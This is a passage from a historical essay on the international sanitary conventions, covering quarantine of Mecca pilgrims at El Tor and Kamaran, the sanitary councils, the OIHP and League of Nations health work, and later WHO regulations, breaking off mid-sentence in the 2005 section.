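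Officials then made most of the pilgrims pay three dollars or give up their possessions, and sent them to Moses' Wells, still in quarantine. Only Egyptians could land. More people starved while the ship waited for permission to go through Suez, and some of the survivors attacked the crew to get the ship's provisions. The captain fled to Suez, and the crew asked for armed guards.

Potts reported that more pilgrims died of starvation than of disease. He believed that Red Sea quarantine was an excuse for local officials to make money from pilgrims, and he wrote to persuade a British vice-consul of this, so he may have exaggerated the officials' greed. But hunger explains both revolts better than a general Muslim objection to quarantine, since the second revolt was directed at the people who controlled the ship's food.

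In July 1893 the director of El Tor asked for help because he had more than 12,000 pilgrims in the camp, twice the number the station was designed for sixteen years earlier, and five more ships were on the way. Huber counts this among the times when revolt seemed imminent, though the director's request does not show that one took place.

### Kamaran and the route from India

The Ottoman authorities ran the quarantine station on Kamaran, a small, barren island off the coast of Yemen. Pilgrims stopped there on their way to Mecca, so its rules could protect people in the Hejaz as well as in Europe. Baron puts the usual stay at ten to fifteen days, again longer than the five days the 1894 convention normally required.

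The station was in poor condition before that convention. In October 1894, *Progress in Medicine*, a column in *The Hospital*, called the station "disgraceful" and welcomed the new rules. The station later had a bacteriological laboratory, basic lodgings and graves for pilgrims who died there.

Officials in India could also stop pilgrims before they left. *The pilgrimage to Mecca*, an official account, describes a plan made during the plague epidemic that began in Bombay in 1896. Pilgrims were to wait in observation camps, have their clothes disinfected and travel by special train to the ship. In Calcutta and Madras they could buy tickets only in the camps. Before officials could carry out the plan, the Secretary of State in London intervened, and on 20 February 1897 the Government of India suspended the pilgrimage for the season.

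Britain had resisted closing the Arabian ports in 1866, but in 1897, as the Venice conference on plague was meeting, it stopped its Indian subjects from leaving on the pilgrimage. The ban spared them the crowding and hunger of a quarantine camp, and probably did more than quarantine would have to keep plague out of Mecca. But it also kept people from making a journey they might have saved for years to afford.

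### First-class passengers, troops and warships

Huber concludes from letters and travel accounts that first-class passengers could expect to pass without interruption, while officials mostly examined and detained the crew and third-class passengers. The conventions distinguished "upper class" from "lower class" pilgrims when they defined a pilgrim ship. Officials seem to have made a similar distinction on ordinary steamers, where the treaties gave them less reason to do so.

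There was some medical basis for this, since first-class passengers had more space and probably cleaner food and water. But cholera's short incubation period doesn't depend on class, and a rich passenger could have swallowed contaminated water in Bombay the day before sailing.

Some pilgrims also hoped that their rank would help them avoid the rules. Sultan Jahan Begam, the ruler of the Indian princely state of Bhopal, expected her "friendship with and fidelity to the British Government" to spare her the regulations.

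Warships were entirely exempt from the international rules. Huber traces this to a report on their bills of health at the 1859 conference. No treaty from that conference came into force, so the report is evidence of what delegates wanted rather than what every port did. The exemption is understandable, since few navies would have let foreign health officers board a warship or detain it during a crisis. But it was based on who owned the ship rather than the health of the people aboard.

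Cholera could spread as easily among soldiers on a naval transport as among pilgrims, because both groups lived close together and shared food and water. Governments still treated the soldiers' journey as necessary and the pilgrims' journey as a danger, even though Muslims considered the pilgrimage a religious duty.

When an ordinary steamer passed through the Suez Canal in quarantine, soldiers patrolled the banks to prevent anyone from leaving the ship. The guards and pilots who had travelled with it then had to stay under observation in a floating station. Stokers and seamen whose work ended at Suez went to Moses' Wells for disinfection and continued to Port Said by train. The ship's next ports received a telegram and could refuse to let it land.

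Telegrams also let officials check a captain's route. Under the system that Austria-Hungary and Britain worked out in 1891, captains declared their course at Suez. If a ship approached a Mediterranean port that its captain had not declared, the government there could punish it. This gave the Mediterranean states some protection without requiring ships to be held in Egypt.

El Tor could hold thousands of passengers at a time, but Moses' Wells could hold only fifty. Its planners evidently expected to land a few people from each mail ship and let the rest continue. Captains had strong reasons to keep even those few on board, and many observers believed they would do all they could to avoid an inspection that cost money or annoyed their better-off passengers.

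### Who ran the sanitary councils

The stations came under sanitary councils with foreign members. There were four of these councils, and they gained their powers in different ways.

The council in Constantinople began with an Ottoman request for help. According to Ersoy and colleagues, the empire set out in 1838 to establish 77 guard posts and quarantine stations but had too few experts of its own. The Sultan approved the council in 1839. In January 1840 the foreign minister, Mustafa Reşit Paşa, invited other governments to send delegates, and the council first met formally in May. Persia and the United States were among those that accepted.

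Ersoy and colleagues give two figures for the council's membership, perhaps from different years. One is 21, including 13 foreigners, and the other is 17, including 9 foreigners. The eight Ottoman members were a minority in both counts, although their government still had to approve most decisions. Four of the eight were physicians with European degrees. Outside the capital, a Muslim administrator and a European physician jointly ran each local office.

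Alexandria's health council was founded in 1831, and from 1843 its foreign delegates could only advise. In 1881 the Egyptian government reorganised the council as an international quarantine board and gave foreign delegates votes again. The Venice conference of 1892 further reduced Egypt's share of the seats. Ruffer led this board, which survived until after the 1938 conference.

The Egyptian and Ottoman systems overlapped. The board in Alexandria ran El Tor, while the council in Constantinople was responsible for the Hejaz and Kamaran. Concepcion points out that pilgrims therefore had to deal with both on one journey. If the two authorities disagreed, a pilgrim could face a second disinfection or another week in quarantine.

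Foreign consuls also controlled the council in Tangier, after the Sultan of Morocco made them responsible for health on the coast in 1840. They could admit or detain ships at the port where most of them lived, but had much less influence inland.

The Teheran council, which dated from the late 1860s, could pass resolutions but had hardly any means of examining passengers at Bushire, the main Persian port on the Gulf. Persia had few trained health officers and little money for stations, and Teheran was hundreds of miles from the Gulf ports. Britain also would not accept the 1894 inspection rules for its own ships at those ports.

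Foreigners had a larger share in making the decisions than in paying for them. The Ottoman and Egyptian governments paid part of the cost, shipowners and pilgrims contributed through health dues, and European governments paid some of the physicians they posted abroad. But when delegates voted for a new disinfecting station in the Red Sea, taxpayers in their own countries did not usually pay to build it.

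### Ottoman resistance and Ottoman uses of quarantine

At the Paris conference of 1894, the Ottoman delegate hardly spoke. He told his British colleague afterwards that he had been "boiling internally" because the conference was legislating on the domestic affairs of Turkey, which he called an independent empire.

The conference also discussed whether to forbid poor Muslims from making the pilgrimage. The Quran requires it only of those who can manage the journey, and some legal schools take this to include being able to support their families while away. *Progress in Medicine* reports that the Turkish delegate replied that a Muslim government could not lawfully forbid them to go. His reply defended both the pilgrims' freedom and the Sultan's authority as protector of the holy cities, because a European conference that decided who could travel to Mecca would have taken over part of the Sultan's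 religious role.

Ottoman officials did not object to quarantine itself. Concepcion notes that people in Constantinople, Tunisia and parts of the Balkans had used it in earlier epidemics. Ottoman statesmen had started the reforms, and the first foreign quarantine doctors in the empire worked for the state or its governors. Some of the early opposition came from Muslim religious scholars, who regarded disease as a punishment from God.

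The Ottoman government could use quarantine to protect its army, which was an early reason for its health reforms. Looking after pilgrims also added to the Sultan's religious standing among Muslims from other countries. Quarantine stations gave officials a reason to stop and question travellers, including foreign subjects who might otherwise have had little contact with the state while passing through the Hejaz.

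The Ottoman Empire built or ran stations well beyond the Red Sea, including at Izmir and at Sinop and Trabzon on the Black Sea. Many of these stations protected Ottoman towns at least as directly as they protected western Europe. The officials who turned back ships at Anadolu Kavağı in 1886 used much the same power that Mediterranean ports had used for centuries.

Egypt had its own interests. The officials who let only Egyptians leave the *Achilles* may have been protecting the country from sick foreigners, but they treated Egyptians as safe after the same voyage and collected money from the other passengers. European governments put heavy pressure on both states, yet local officials could still choose whom to admit and how much to charge.

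### Did the controls work?

The controls failed to protect the pilgrims of 1893, even by the lower of two estimates of that year's deaths. One medical estimate put the deaths at 30,336 out of about 200,500 pilgrims, or 15 per cent. *Progress in Medicine* gives 60,000, which would be about 30 per cent, in a passage about the campaign of Ernest Hart, an English medical editor who wanted reforms at Mecca and had reason to stress the danger. Nobody could have counted deaths in such a crowd as precisely as the lower figure implies.

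After nearly thirty years of conferences and two large quarantine stations, an outbreak at Mecca could still kill about 15 per cent of pilgrims, hardly an improvement on 1865. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, a medical history, puts cholera deaths in that year at about 17 per cent of 90,000 pilgrims, but the estimates are too rough for the difference to mean much.

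El Tor could not have prevented these deaths, because pilgrims reached it only after leaving the Hejaz. Kamaran might have kept some infected people out, but pilgrims also came by other routes. Clean water in Mecca would have protected pilgrims wherever they came from.

In February 1894 the Government of India supplied clean water at a fair in Allahabad, showing that this was possible for a large religious gathering. According to *Progress in Medicine*, three million pilgrims attended. The column praises the arrangements but gives no death rates, so it does not show how many lives they saved. In January 1895, in *Medical News from India*, Hart described a meeting where he had urged Indian Muslims to ask the Sherif of Mecca and the Sultan for similar improvements. The audience applauded. The conventions had focused much more on stopping pilgrims after the pilgrimage than on improvements like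 these.

Whether cholera reached Egypt was a better test of the quarantine station at El Tor, since Egypt was the first country beyond it. In August 1902, with Egypt already in the middle of one of its worst cholera epidemics, the editor of the nursing supplement wrote that officials seemed to have taken every possible precaution with the pilgrims.

Naguib Mahfouz, then a medical student, went to Musha, the village in Upper Egypt where doctors first reported the disease. He mapped the deaths and the wells, and traced the outbreak to a well hidden inside a house. The village mayor had brought holy water home from Mecca and poured it into the well. If Mahfouz was right, the staff at El Tor had disinfected the pilgrims' clothes with heat but let the contaminated water through.

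Mahfouz told the story in memoirs published more than sixty years later, so some details may be unreliable. A pilgrim without symptoms could also have brought the infection. In either case, the condition of the village's wells determined what happened next. Baron points out that the foreign-owned company responsible for urban water had concentrated on wealthier districts, and that twenty years of British occupation had brought very little clean water to the villages of Upper Egypt.

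Longer quarantine could not easily solve the problem of infected people without symptoms. Doctors at the El Tor quarantine station had noticed unusual cholera-like bacteria since 1897. In 1905 one of them, Felix Gotschlich, published a description of bacteria from two returning pilgrims, which he did not think were cholera. The El Tor strain, named after the station, later caused the pandemic that began in Indonesia in 1961. Many carriers never felt ill, so two weeks of twice-daily examinations could miss them.

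The system's main purpose was to protect Europe, and its success there is harder to judge. Howard-Jones claimed that cholera never entered Europe through the Suez Canal. Koch thought it usually came by land. The epidemic of 1892 supports Koch's view, because it reached Hamburg after passing through Persia and Russia. The following year, a London medical officer's report in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse* described cases in Russia, Austrian Galicia and several parts of France by June. About 40,000 pilgrims had passed Suez on their way to Mecca but had not yet returned, so they could not have caused these outbreaks.

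*In Search of a Lost Father* (Lippi, Varotto and colleagues, 2022) contradicts Howard-Jones. It says that ships that had come through the canal brought cholera to France in 1884, after the Suez Canal Company had objected to Adrien Proust's proposals for stricter controls, but it does not name a ship. It also credits cordons with confining the disease to Toulon and Marseilles, although cholera killed thousands of people in Naples that year. This evidence is too thin to settle the origin of the epidemic, but it is enough to make Howard-Jones's "never" doubtful.

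Even if Howard-Jones was right, the stations may have been mostly unnecessary because very little cholera travelled towards the canal, or they may have stopped the cholera that did. They certainly caught some cases, since Aida became ill at El Tor and would otherwise have continued her journey while infectious. Nobody can tell how many other patients would have started an outbreak, because their destinations had very different water supplies.

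According to *Cholera, quarantine and the English preventive system, 1850–1895*, Britain avoided epidemic cholera after 1870 by watching arrivals, isolating the sick and disinfecting their belongings. In 1893 the London County Council recorded a ship on which three pilgrims from Jeddah had died of cholera during the voyage. The ship was "simply detained for disinfection". *Cholera and Its Prevention*, published in an American medical journal in 1884, had already contrasted England's success with the failure of quarantine in southern Europe.

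Britain's record shows that a country could stay free of epidemics without long quarantine, though its distance from Egypt and its better water also helped.

The strongest evidence for sanitation is that cholera in 1892 was worse in Hamburg than in Altona, which filtered its water. Travellers exposed both towns equally, so controls at Suez and El Tor cannot explain the difference. This makes cleaner water the more likely main cause of Europe's long decline in cholera, with border controls preventing some introductions that might have become serious in towns like Hamburg.

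## From a European system to a wider one, 1907–1938

Delegates at the 1903 Paris conference asked for a permanent office, so that governments could discuss health rules without calling a conference each time. France finished drafting a plan for one in August 1907, and delegates met in Rome on 3 December to discuss it. Six days later they signed the Rome Arrangement, which created the Office international d'hygiène publique (OIHP), with its seat in Paris and French as its working language.

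### The office in Paris

Twelve states founded the OIHP: Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Egypt, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Russia, Spain, Switzerland and the United States. Persia joined in 1909 and the Ottoman Empire in 1911. Romania took part in the talks but did not join until 1921, and Germany did not join until 1928.

The office could do very little on its own authority. Its statutes forbade it to interfere in the administration of any state. Its main task was to collect laws, statistics and news about infectious disease, especially cholera, plague and yellow fever, and pass them on to its members. *International health work* (Borowy, 2011) contrasts it with the American republics' bureau, which could act against disease. The OIHP could not send a doctor to an infected port or rule that a government had broken a convention. When plague appeared in several Mediterranean ports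 in 1930, for example, its committee began by asking for information on the type and quantity of vaccine sent out.

The Office International d'Hygiène Publique had influence mostly because it prepared the next convention. Each member appointed a technical representative to a permanent committee, which first met at the French foreign ministry in November 1908. The representatives were usually senior health officials who met regularly, so they could settle much of a draft before the diplomats arrived.

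The OIHP's ordinary budget was 150,000 francs a year, about £6,000 at the time. Members chose one of six classes of contribution, from 25 units in the highest to 3 in the lowest, and those in a higher class had more votes. A rich state could therefore gain more influence over the office by paying more, but its votes could not force another government to change its quarantine rules.

Colonies could join separately. British India entered in 1908, along with Tunisia, a French protectorate. Algeria followed in 1910 and French Indochina in 1914. By 1933 the office had about fifty members, and roughly a dozen of them were colonies, protectorates or other dependent territories. France and the territories it controlled accounted for eight:

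| Member | Year of entry |
|---|---|
| France | 1907 |
| Tunisia | 1908 |
| Algeria | 1910 |
| Indochina | 1914 |
| French West Africa | 1920 |
| Madagascar | 1920 |
| Morocco | 1920 |
| French Equatorial Africa | 1929 |

The United States had one entry and China had none. A doctor representing French West Africa answered to a colonial government and, through it, to Paris, so the growth from twelve members to fifty is a poor measure of how widely governments shared control. Giving colonies their own representatives still made some sense, because health officers in India knew more about cholera than anyone in London, and the Indian government's interests sometimes differed from Britain's. But the people living under colonial governments had almost no part in choosing their representatives.

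### The American bureau and yellow fever

The American republics already had a permanent office, the International Sanitary Bureau, which their delegates had set up in Washington in December 1902. It later became the Pan American Sanitary Bureau. The republics' main concern was yellow fever, and by 1902 American army doctors had confirmed Carlos Finlay's theory that mosquitoes carried it.

A mosquito that bites a yellow fever patient in the first days of illness can infect other people, but only after the virus has developed inside it, which usually takes more than a week. A patient behind a mosquito net is therefore no danger to his neighbours, and his luggage does not spread the disease. A passenger infected by a bite will normally fall ill within six days. Port doctors needed to protect patients from mosquitoes, kill the insects on board and watch the other passengers for a few days.

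The American republics put these ideas into a convention they signed in Washington in 1905. It followed the Paris text of 1903 closely on plague and cholera but dealt with yellow fever as a disease carried by mosquitoes.

Yellow fever also gave the Americas a convincing example of controlling a disease at its source. In 1901 the American army in Havana began to drain or cover the standing water where mosquitoes bred, and the disease disappeared from the city within months. This protected Havana's people as well as the ports that traded with it. The army could do this because it was occupying Cuba. When the occupation ended, the United States made Cuba promise by treaty to continue the sanitary work, to protect both Cubans and the southern ports of the United States. European governments had never obtained such a promise from Britain about India.

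The bureau made the American republics less dependent on Paris, but not equal to one another. It coordinated the yellow fever campaign from Washington, and successive US surgeons general headed it until 1947. Yet Latin American doctors such as Finlay in Cuba and Oswaldo Cruz in Brazil had done some of the most important work on the disease.

By 1911 the two systems were running side by side. The Pan American Union's *Transactions of the fifth International Sanitary Conference of the American Republics* (1913) records a meeting in Santiago, Chile, from 5 to 11 November 1911. The next conference in Paris opened on 7 November.

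### Paris, 1911–12

The Paris conference lasted until 17 January 1912. Many Latin American republics took part, as did Siam, so the meeting was no longer almost entirely European. The delegates had to revise the convention of 1903 and decide what to do about healthy carriers of cholera.

Carriers threatened the system of ship inspection because the only way to find them was to test their stools in a laboratory. If ports tested every passenger from an infected country, inspection could become slower than the quarantine it had replaced.

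German doctors who tested for carriers at the Russian frontier had found three positives in 5,200 stools, or about one in 1,700. This low rate was a strong argument against testing everyone. A port that tested a thousand passengers from one ship would more often than not find no carriers, but it would still have to hold the passengers until their results were ready and pay for the laboratory.

The German figures were a weaker argument for ignoring carriers. The rate at one frontier was poor evidence of the risk from a ship coming straight from a city with an epidemic, and a single test could miss someone who passed the bacteria only intermittently. The figures were most useful for deciding where to test, since a laboratory would do more good testing people who had shared a house or cabin with a patient than testing everyone who crossed a border.

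Gotschlich's cultures from El Tor had also raised doubts about which bacteria counted as cholera. A port that detained every passenger whose culture looked suspicious might hold people who carried harmless bacteria. The delegates did not require ports to test all healthy travellers.

They also disagreed about whether European and non-European states should have separate rules. The 1903 convention had a special part for countries outside Europe, which put Rio de Janeiro and New York in the same category as the Persian Gulf. This was hard to defend on medical grounds, since the United States had laboratories, trained port doctors and recent success against yellow fever, while some European ports still had dirty water. It would have made more sense to base the rules on a port's condition than on its continent.

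The convention of 1912 had 160 articles, 24 fewer than its predecessor, and covered yellow fever as well as cholera and plague. It kept special provisions for the East, the Suez Canal and the pilgrimage. The American republics could resist being treated as a source of infection because they had enough delegates and their own system as an alternative. Persia and the Ottoman Empire had neither. Although more states were now represented in Paris, the strictest controls still applied to much the same places.

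Governments had little time to apply the new rules before the First World War. They deposited the first ratifications only in October 1920. By then, the Ottoman government no longer controlled Mecca and epidemics were spreading through eastern Europe.

### The League of Nations and its rival

Typhus, which lice carry, killed enormous numbers of people in Russia and Poland after the war. The conventions did not cover it, and the OIHP had no doctors or money to send. The League of Nations, founded in 1920 to keep the peace, had a broader mandate. Its founding treaty committed members to act on "matters of international concern for the prevention and control of disease".

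The obvious plan was to bring the OIHP into the League, but according to Borowy, neither France nor the United States would accept this. The United States belonged to the office but had refused to join the League, and France hosted the office. The League therefore had to create its own health organisation, and from the early 1920s Europe had two international health bodies, one in Paris and one in Geneva.

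Governments appointed the members of the OIHP's committee in Paris to represent them. The League's Health Committee instead consisted of twelve to twenty experts from various countries, who met once or twice a year to choose a programme that a small permanent staff in Geneva carried out. A compromise in 1923 made the Paris committee an advisory council to the League's health organisation but left the OIHP independent. The two bodies continued to compete, and some people belonged to both. George Buchanan of the British Ministry of Health reported to London on the meetings of each, and later chaired the Paris committee.

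The rivalry was partly about what an international health body was for. The OIHP oversaw the conventions, which had always dealt with diseases that crossed borders, while the League's experts could take up almost any health problem. Borowy, in *International Social Medicine between the Wars*, calls the League's body the first worldwide health organisation with a comprehensive mandate. She thinks this freedom both helped and harmed the experts, because in the 1920s they worked on many unrelated problems without a clear direction.

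Their most solid success was in laboratory work. Serum, which doctors used to treat diphtheria and tetanus, came from animals, and its strength varied from batch to batch. Before the war, Paul Ehrlich's institute in Frankfurt had kept a standard sample for other laboratories to measure against. The war cut those laboratories off from the institute, and countries began to use different units, so a doctor who followed a foreign textbook could give the wrong dose.

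In December 1921 the Danish scientist Thorvald Madsen brought together experts from both sides of the First World War, and they agreed that his institute in Copenhagen should keep the new standards. By 1935 the League's commission had set 29 standards for products including sera, vitamins and hormones, and laboratories in Copenhagen and London sent out free samples. In 1937 the commission announced that 31 countries had adopted its units, though its regional figures add up to only 30. Nineteen were in Europe and one was in Africa. The standards were useful to doctors with a good laboratory nearby, but most of the world's patients did not have access to one.

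The League's work on malaria brought it closer to the needs of poor countries. Its Malaria Commission, formed in 1924, toured affected regions and soon disagreed about what to do. Colonel S. P. James, a British member, wanted better food and housing and large supplies of quinine. This infuriated Lewis Hackett of the Rockefeller Foundation, a wealthy American charity, who wanted to attack the mosquitoes. The commission's 1927 report was closer to James's view, arguing that most places could not afford to eliminate malaria and should try to reduce it substantially.

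Hackett had money to spend and the League did not, so each recommended the sort of work they could afford. Borowy warns against treating this as a simple quarrel between two organisations, because scientists within the commission also disagreed. The League's courses were probably more useful than its report. More than 250 people attended them between 1926 and 1930, and similar teaching began in Hanoi and Singapore.

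None of this work depended on stopping ships. Malaria killed vast numbers of people in the colonies, but it rarely threatened northern European ports, and the sanitary conventions had ignored it. The League's experts treated it as a problem because people were dying of it. In the 1930s they also studied nutrition, rural health and housing. The purpose of the work had changed, but this shifted less power than it might have, because the League could recommend clean water or better houses but could not pay for them.

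### Colonial governments and the Singapore bureau

The League's most important work for the conventions was in Asia. In May 1922 the Japanese scientist Mikinosuke Miyajima wrote a memorandum on the need for epidemic intelligence (quick, regular news of where disease was present) in the Far East. The League sent Norman White, who had worked in the Indian medical service, to inspect Asian ports. In his 1923 report, he proposed a separate sanitary convention for the region.

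Governments in the region commented on his draft over the next two years. Japan, China and the self-governing British dominion of Australia replied for themselves, while the Government of India replied through the India Office in London. No separate treaty followed, but the governments agreed to exchange information. Their representatives met in Singapore in February 1925, and the League opened its Eastern Bureau there soon afterwards under Gilbert Brooke, a port health officer in the city. The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund the bureau.

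The bureau worked by telegraph and radio. Each week the ports reported their cases of plague, cholera, smallpox and other diseases, along with any infected ships. The staff in Singapore compiled the reports and sent them to the whole region.

Suppose cholera broke out in Calcutta while a steamer was sailing from there to Java. Under the old system, the port doctor in Java had to rely on the ship's bill of health, which might have been accurate when issued but out of date a few days later. With the weekly bulletin, he could learn of the outbreak before the ship arrived and have a hospital bed and a laboratory ready. If the bulletin showed that Calcutta was free of cholera, he could let the passengers land with much less delay.

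The reporting system worked only if port officials reported disease honestly, and they had the same reasons to hide it as Hamburg's officials in 1892. Because reports were due every week, a missing one was easy to notice. In return for reporting, each port received news from all the others. But the reports covered harbours much better than the countryside behind them, where most people lived and colonial governments had few doctors.

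The bureau depended on colonial governments. British Singapore hosted it, and French Indochina and the Dutch East Indies had radio stations that could broadcast its bulletins. Colonial health officials sat on its advisory council beside officials from independent states such as Japan and Siam. The council met in Singapore in January 1926 and at Bandoeng (now Bandung), in Dutch Java, in February 1930.

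Decisions about Asian ports thus moved from Paris to Asia, though European officials working there made most of them. These officials had more reason than a diplomat in Paris to care about an outbreak in Rangoon or Saigon, because it would reach their own ports first. Japan, which also had colonies, gained influence as an Asian power. The Indians, Vietnamese and Javanese whose illnesses the bulletins reported gained some protection but had hardly any say in these decisions.

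China used public health to defend its independence. Pneumonic plague, which spreads through the air, killed tens of thousands of people in Manchuria in 1910–11. Russia and Japan both had troops and railways there, and either could have used the epidemic as an excuse to take control. The Chinese government put the Cambridge-trained physician Wu Lien-teh in charge of fighting the plague and then invited foreign scientists to a conference at Mukden. The plague service he founded in 1912 lasted until 1931, the year Japan invaded.

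By 1937 the League's work in Asia had moved well beyond ports. That year, government delegates at a conference on rural health in Bandoeng also discussed village reconstruction and land reform. These subjects were much closer to the causes of disease than anything in the conventions, and land reform was awkward for colonial rulers.

### Paris, 1926

More than fifty states took part in the thirteenth conference, which met in Paris from 10 May to 21 June 1926. They produced a convention of 172 articles that came into force in 1928.

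*Globalizing the 1926 International Sanitary Convention* (Sealey 2011) identifies two important changes: the convention relied more on epidemic intelligence and less on quarantine, and it divided the world into formal regional networks under one global agreement. Earlier rules had concentrated on Europe and the routes that led to it. Governments could now use the same convention to protect Java from a ship that came from Bombay and never went near Suez.

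The networks built largely on what already existed. Singapore collected reports for the East, the Pan American Sanitary Bureau for the Americas, and the quarantine board in Alexandria for the Near East. The American republics had signed their own sanitary code in Havana in November 1924 and did not want to replace it. White attended the Havana conference for the League, so the planners of the global system knew about the code.

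The convention also settled part of the dispute between the OIHP in Paris and the League in Geneva. Governments had to send their notifications to one another and to the OIHP, which could make arrangements with the League's health organisation and the American bureau. The League thus kept its network in Singapore, while the OIHP kept the legal right to receive the reports. The arrangement was untidy, but governments did not have to choose between the two organisations.

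Sealey argues that political spheres of influence shaped these sanitary regions but did not entirely determine them. The Singapore bureau fits this description. It was in a British colony and depended on colonial governments, but a Japanese proposal had helped to start it, American money supported it, and the League ran it.

The duty to report disease became broader. A government had to notify the others immediately of:

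- its first confirmed case of plague, cholera or yellow fever;
- the first confirmed case of one of these diseases outside an area already affected;
- an epidemic of typhus or smallpox.

Typhus and smallpox were new to the convention, and the notification rule for them was looser. A government had to notify other governments of a single case of cholera, but not of a single case of smallpox. Henri Carrière, the Swiss delegate, objected to including smallpox at all. According to Howard-Jones, he argued that it existed everywhere and so had no place in an international convention.

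Carrière had a practical point, since reports of every case of a common disease could have obscured more urgent reports. But his argument also shows how much depended on which diseases were common in Europe. Cholera was always present in Bengal, and nobody had suggested leaving it out of a convention for that reason. Ports could prevent smallpox by vaccination, which made it better suited to international rules than cholera had been in 1851.

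The convention also dealt more thoroughly with rats. Shipowners had to keep their vessels practically free of rats or have the vessels fumigated, whether they came from Liverpool or Bombay. A certificate that this had been done was normally valid for six months, and a port could check it and let the ship in without repeating the work.

The convention of 1926 brought many more countries into the system, but the pilgrimage still had its own rules, and European empires controlled part of its quarantine at least as firmly as before. Britain had taken Kamaran from the Ottomans during the war, and on 19 June 1926, two days before the conference ended, it signed an agreement with the Netherlands to run the island's quarantine station jointly. Many of the pilgrims who stopped there were subjects of British India or the Dutch East Indies, so the colonial governments were responsible for people they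 already ruled, on an island previously under Muslim authority.

### Rules for aircraft

Air travel removed the long journey times that had given health officers some protection even in the age of steamships. A passenger infected with yellow fever could fly across a continent well within the six days that symptoms may take to appear, and an infected mosquito could travel in the cabin. This especially worried governments in Asia, where mosquitoes capable of spreading yellow fever were common but the disease had never become established.

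Governments agreed on an International Sanitary Convention for Aerial Navigation without holding another conference. They signed it at The Hague on 12 April 1933, and it came into force on 1 August 1935. It extended existing rules to aircraft but did not change who made them. It covered the same five diseases as the convention of 1926 and provided for airports with medical services. In regions with yellow fever, special airports were to be kept free of mosquitoes so that officials could protect a plane before it left. Only about ten countries formally ratified the convention.

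### The end of the Egyptian board

Turkey recovered control of its quarantine service much earlier than Egypt. It had defeated the Allies' postwar plan to partition it, and in the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne the other powers agreed to abolish both the capitulations and the health council in Constantinople. Egypt had been formally independent since 1922, but British troops remained there and the quarantine board in Alexandria still had its foreign members.

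The board's legal basis weakened in the 1930s. Britain recognised Egypt's sovereignty more fully in a 1936 treaty, although it kept troops by the canal. In 1937 the capitulatory powers met at Montreux in Switzerland and agreed to end their privileges in Egypt. After that, it was difficult to justify giving foreign delegates a vote on how Egypt ran its ports.

The fourteenth and last International Sanitary Conference met in Paris on Egypt's initiative from 28 to 31 October 1938. It lasted four days, compared with almost six months for the first. The delegates agreed unanimously to dissolve the board and transfer its work to the Egyptian government.

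In 1938 foreign states gave up votes they had held in Alexandria since 1881. Egypt could now appoint the doctors at Suez and El Tor, decide how to spend the money and dismiss an official who had insulted it, which the consuls had refused to allow a century earlier. This shifted power more clearly than any other change the conferences had made since 1907. New members had joined the OIHP and new diseases had entered the conventions, but most decisions had stayed with the governments that already made them.

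Egypt still had to follow the international rules on ships in the canal, and other governments could complain if it did not. But it had accepted these rules as a party to the 1926 convention, and it now applied them as France did in Marseilles. Returning pilgrims still had to stop at El Tor. War broke out in Europe ten months after the conference, so the new Egyptian service had little time to operate in normal conditions.

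## What later health law kept and changed, 1944–2026

Later health law has kept four features of the sanitary conventions in some form: a list of the diseases covered, a duty on governments to report them, limits on how other governments may respond, and special rules for travellers whom officials consider a particular risk. The list is now much longer and the limits much weaker.

During the Second World War, the German occupation of Paris cut the OIHP off from many of its members. In Washington in December 1944, governments amended the 1926 and 1933 conventions and temporarily gave the office's duties to UNRRA, the Allied relief agency. The WHO later took over those duties.

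### The regulations of 1951

The WHO's founders dealt with slow ratification by letting regulations bind member states without it. *The containment bias of the WHO International Health Regulations* (Le Moli, 2023) describes how the World Health Assembly, where every member state has one vote, can adopt regulations on quarantine and other ways to prevent the international spread of disease. These bind all members except those that reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline. A government that does nothing has therefore accepted the regulations, whereas inaction left governments outside the convention of 1912.

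The Assembly first used this power in May 1951, when it adopted the International Sanitary Regulations to replace the old conventions. The Regulations covered the five diseases of the 1926 convention (cholera, plague, yellow fever, typhus and smallpox) and added relapsing fever, which lice and ticks spread. A government had to notify the WHO within 24 hours of learning of a first case.

The regulations also set the maximum measures a state could take against international traffic. A port could isolate an unvaccinated traveller from a cholera area for up to five days, the incubation period delegates had used since 1892. This was the firmest version of the limit governments had been negotiating since 1851, but the WHO had no means of enforcing it.

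### The end of the pilgrimage clauses

The 1951 regulations still had annexes on the Mecca pilgrimage. These kept much of the 1894 system, including hygiene standards for pilgrim ships, and extended it to aircraft. The Assembly deleted the annexes in May 1956, ninety years after the Constantinople conference had proposed quarantine stations for pilgrims. Saudi Arabia, which had ruled the Hejaz since the 1920s, had built a large quarantine station near Jeddah and could run the controls itself. Many pilgrims were also now citizens of independent countries, such as India, Pakistan and Indonesia, that had votes in the Assembly.

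The 1969 regulations kept a more general version of the special rules, letting governments take additional measures against migrants, nomads, seasonal workers and people travelling to periodic mass gatherings. The pilgrimage was plainly one of these gatherings, and the other groups were much like the emigrants and vagrants in the Dresden convention of 1893.

Large gatherings carry a real risk of infection, and Saudi Arabia still requires pilgrims to be vaccinated against meningitis. But the host country now makes this rule, and the rule protects pilgrims as well as the places they return to.

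### The regulations of 1969

In 1969 the Assembly revised the regulations, renamed them the International Health Regulations (IHR), and removed typhus and relapsing fever from the list. Le Moli writes that it removed them because rich countries no longer considered them a threat. In 1981, after vaccination had eradicated smallpox, the Assembly removed it too. The regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, the same three diseases as the draft of 1851.

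The short list made the duty to notify almost useless against new diseases. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, but the regulations did not require governments to report it. Many countries nevertheless demanded HIV tests from foreigners or refused entry to those with the virus, and the United States kept such a ban from 1987 until 2010. The regulations did not allow states to demand HIV certificates, but the WHO could do little more than object.

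Reporting a listed disease could also be expensive. After Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries restricted Peruvian food, and after India reported plague in 1994, airlines cancelled flights there. Common estimates put the losses in trade and tourism at about $770 million for Peru and $1.7 billion for India. These estimates are rough because some tourists would have stayed away without any official restriction, but they were large enough for other governments to notice.

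Kirchhelle and Podolsky (2022), in *An Awkward Fit*, record critics' complaints that governments ignored the regulations and that there was no means of responding to new diseases. The Assembly called for a revision in 1995. Progress was slow until 2003, when SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a new coronavirus, spread from China to more than two dozen countries. SARS had been circulating in southern China since November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. It had not been required to report it earlier because SARS was not on the regulations' list of notifiable diseases.

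### The rewrite of 2005

The Assembly adopted the new regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. They apply to any illness that could seriously harm people, whatever its cause, including chemical and radioactive releases. They still define old terms such as free pratique, which now applies to aircraft and road vehicles as well as ships.

Instead of checking a disease against a list, officials now ask four questions about an event:

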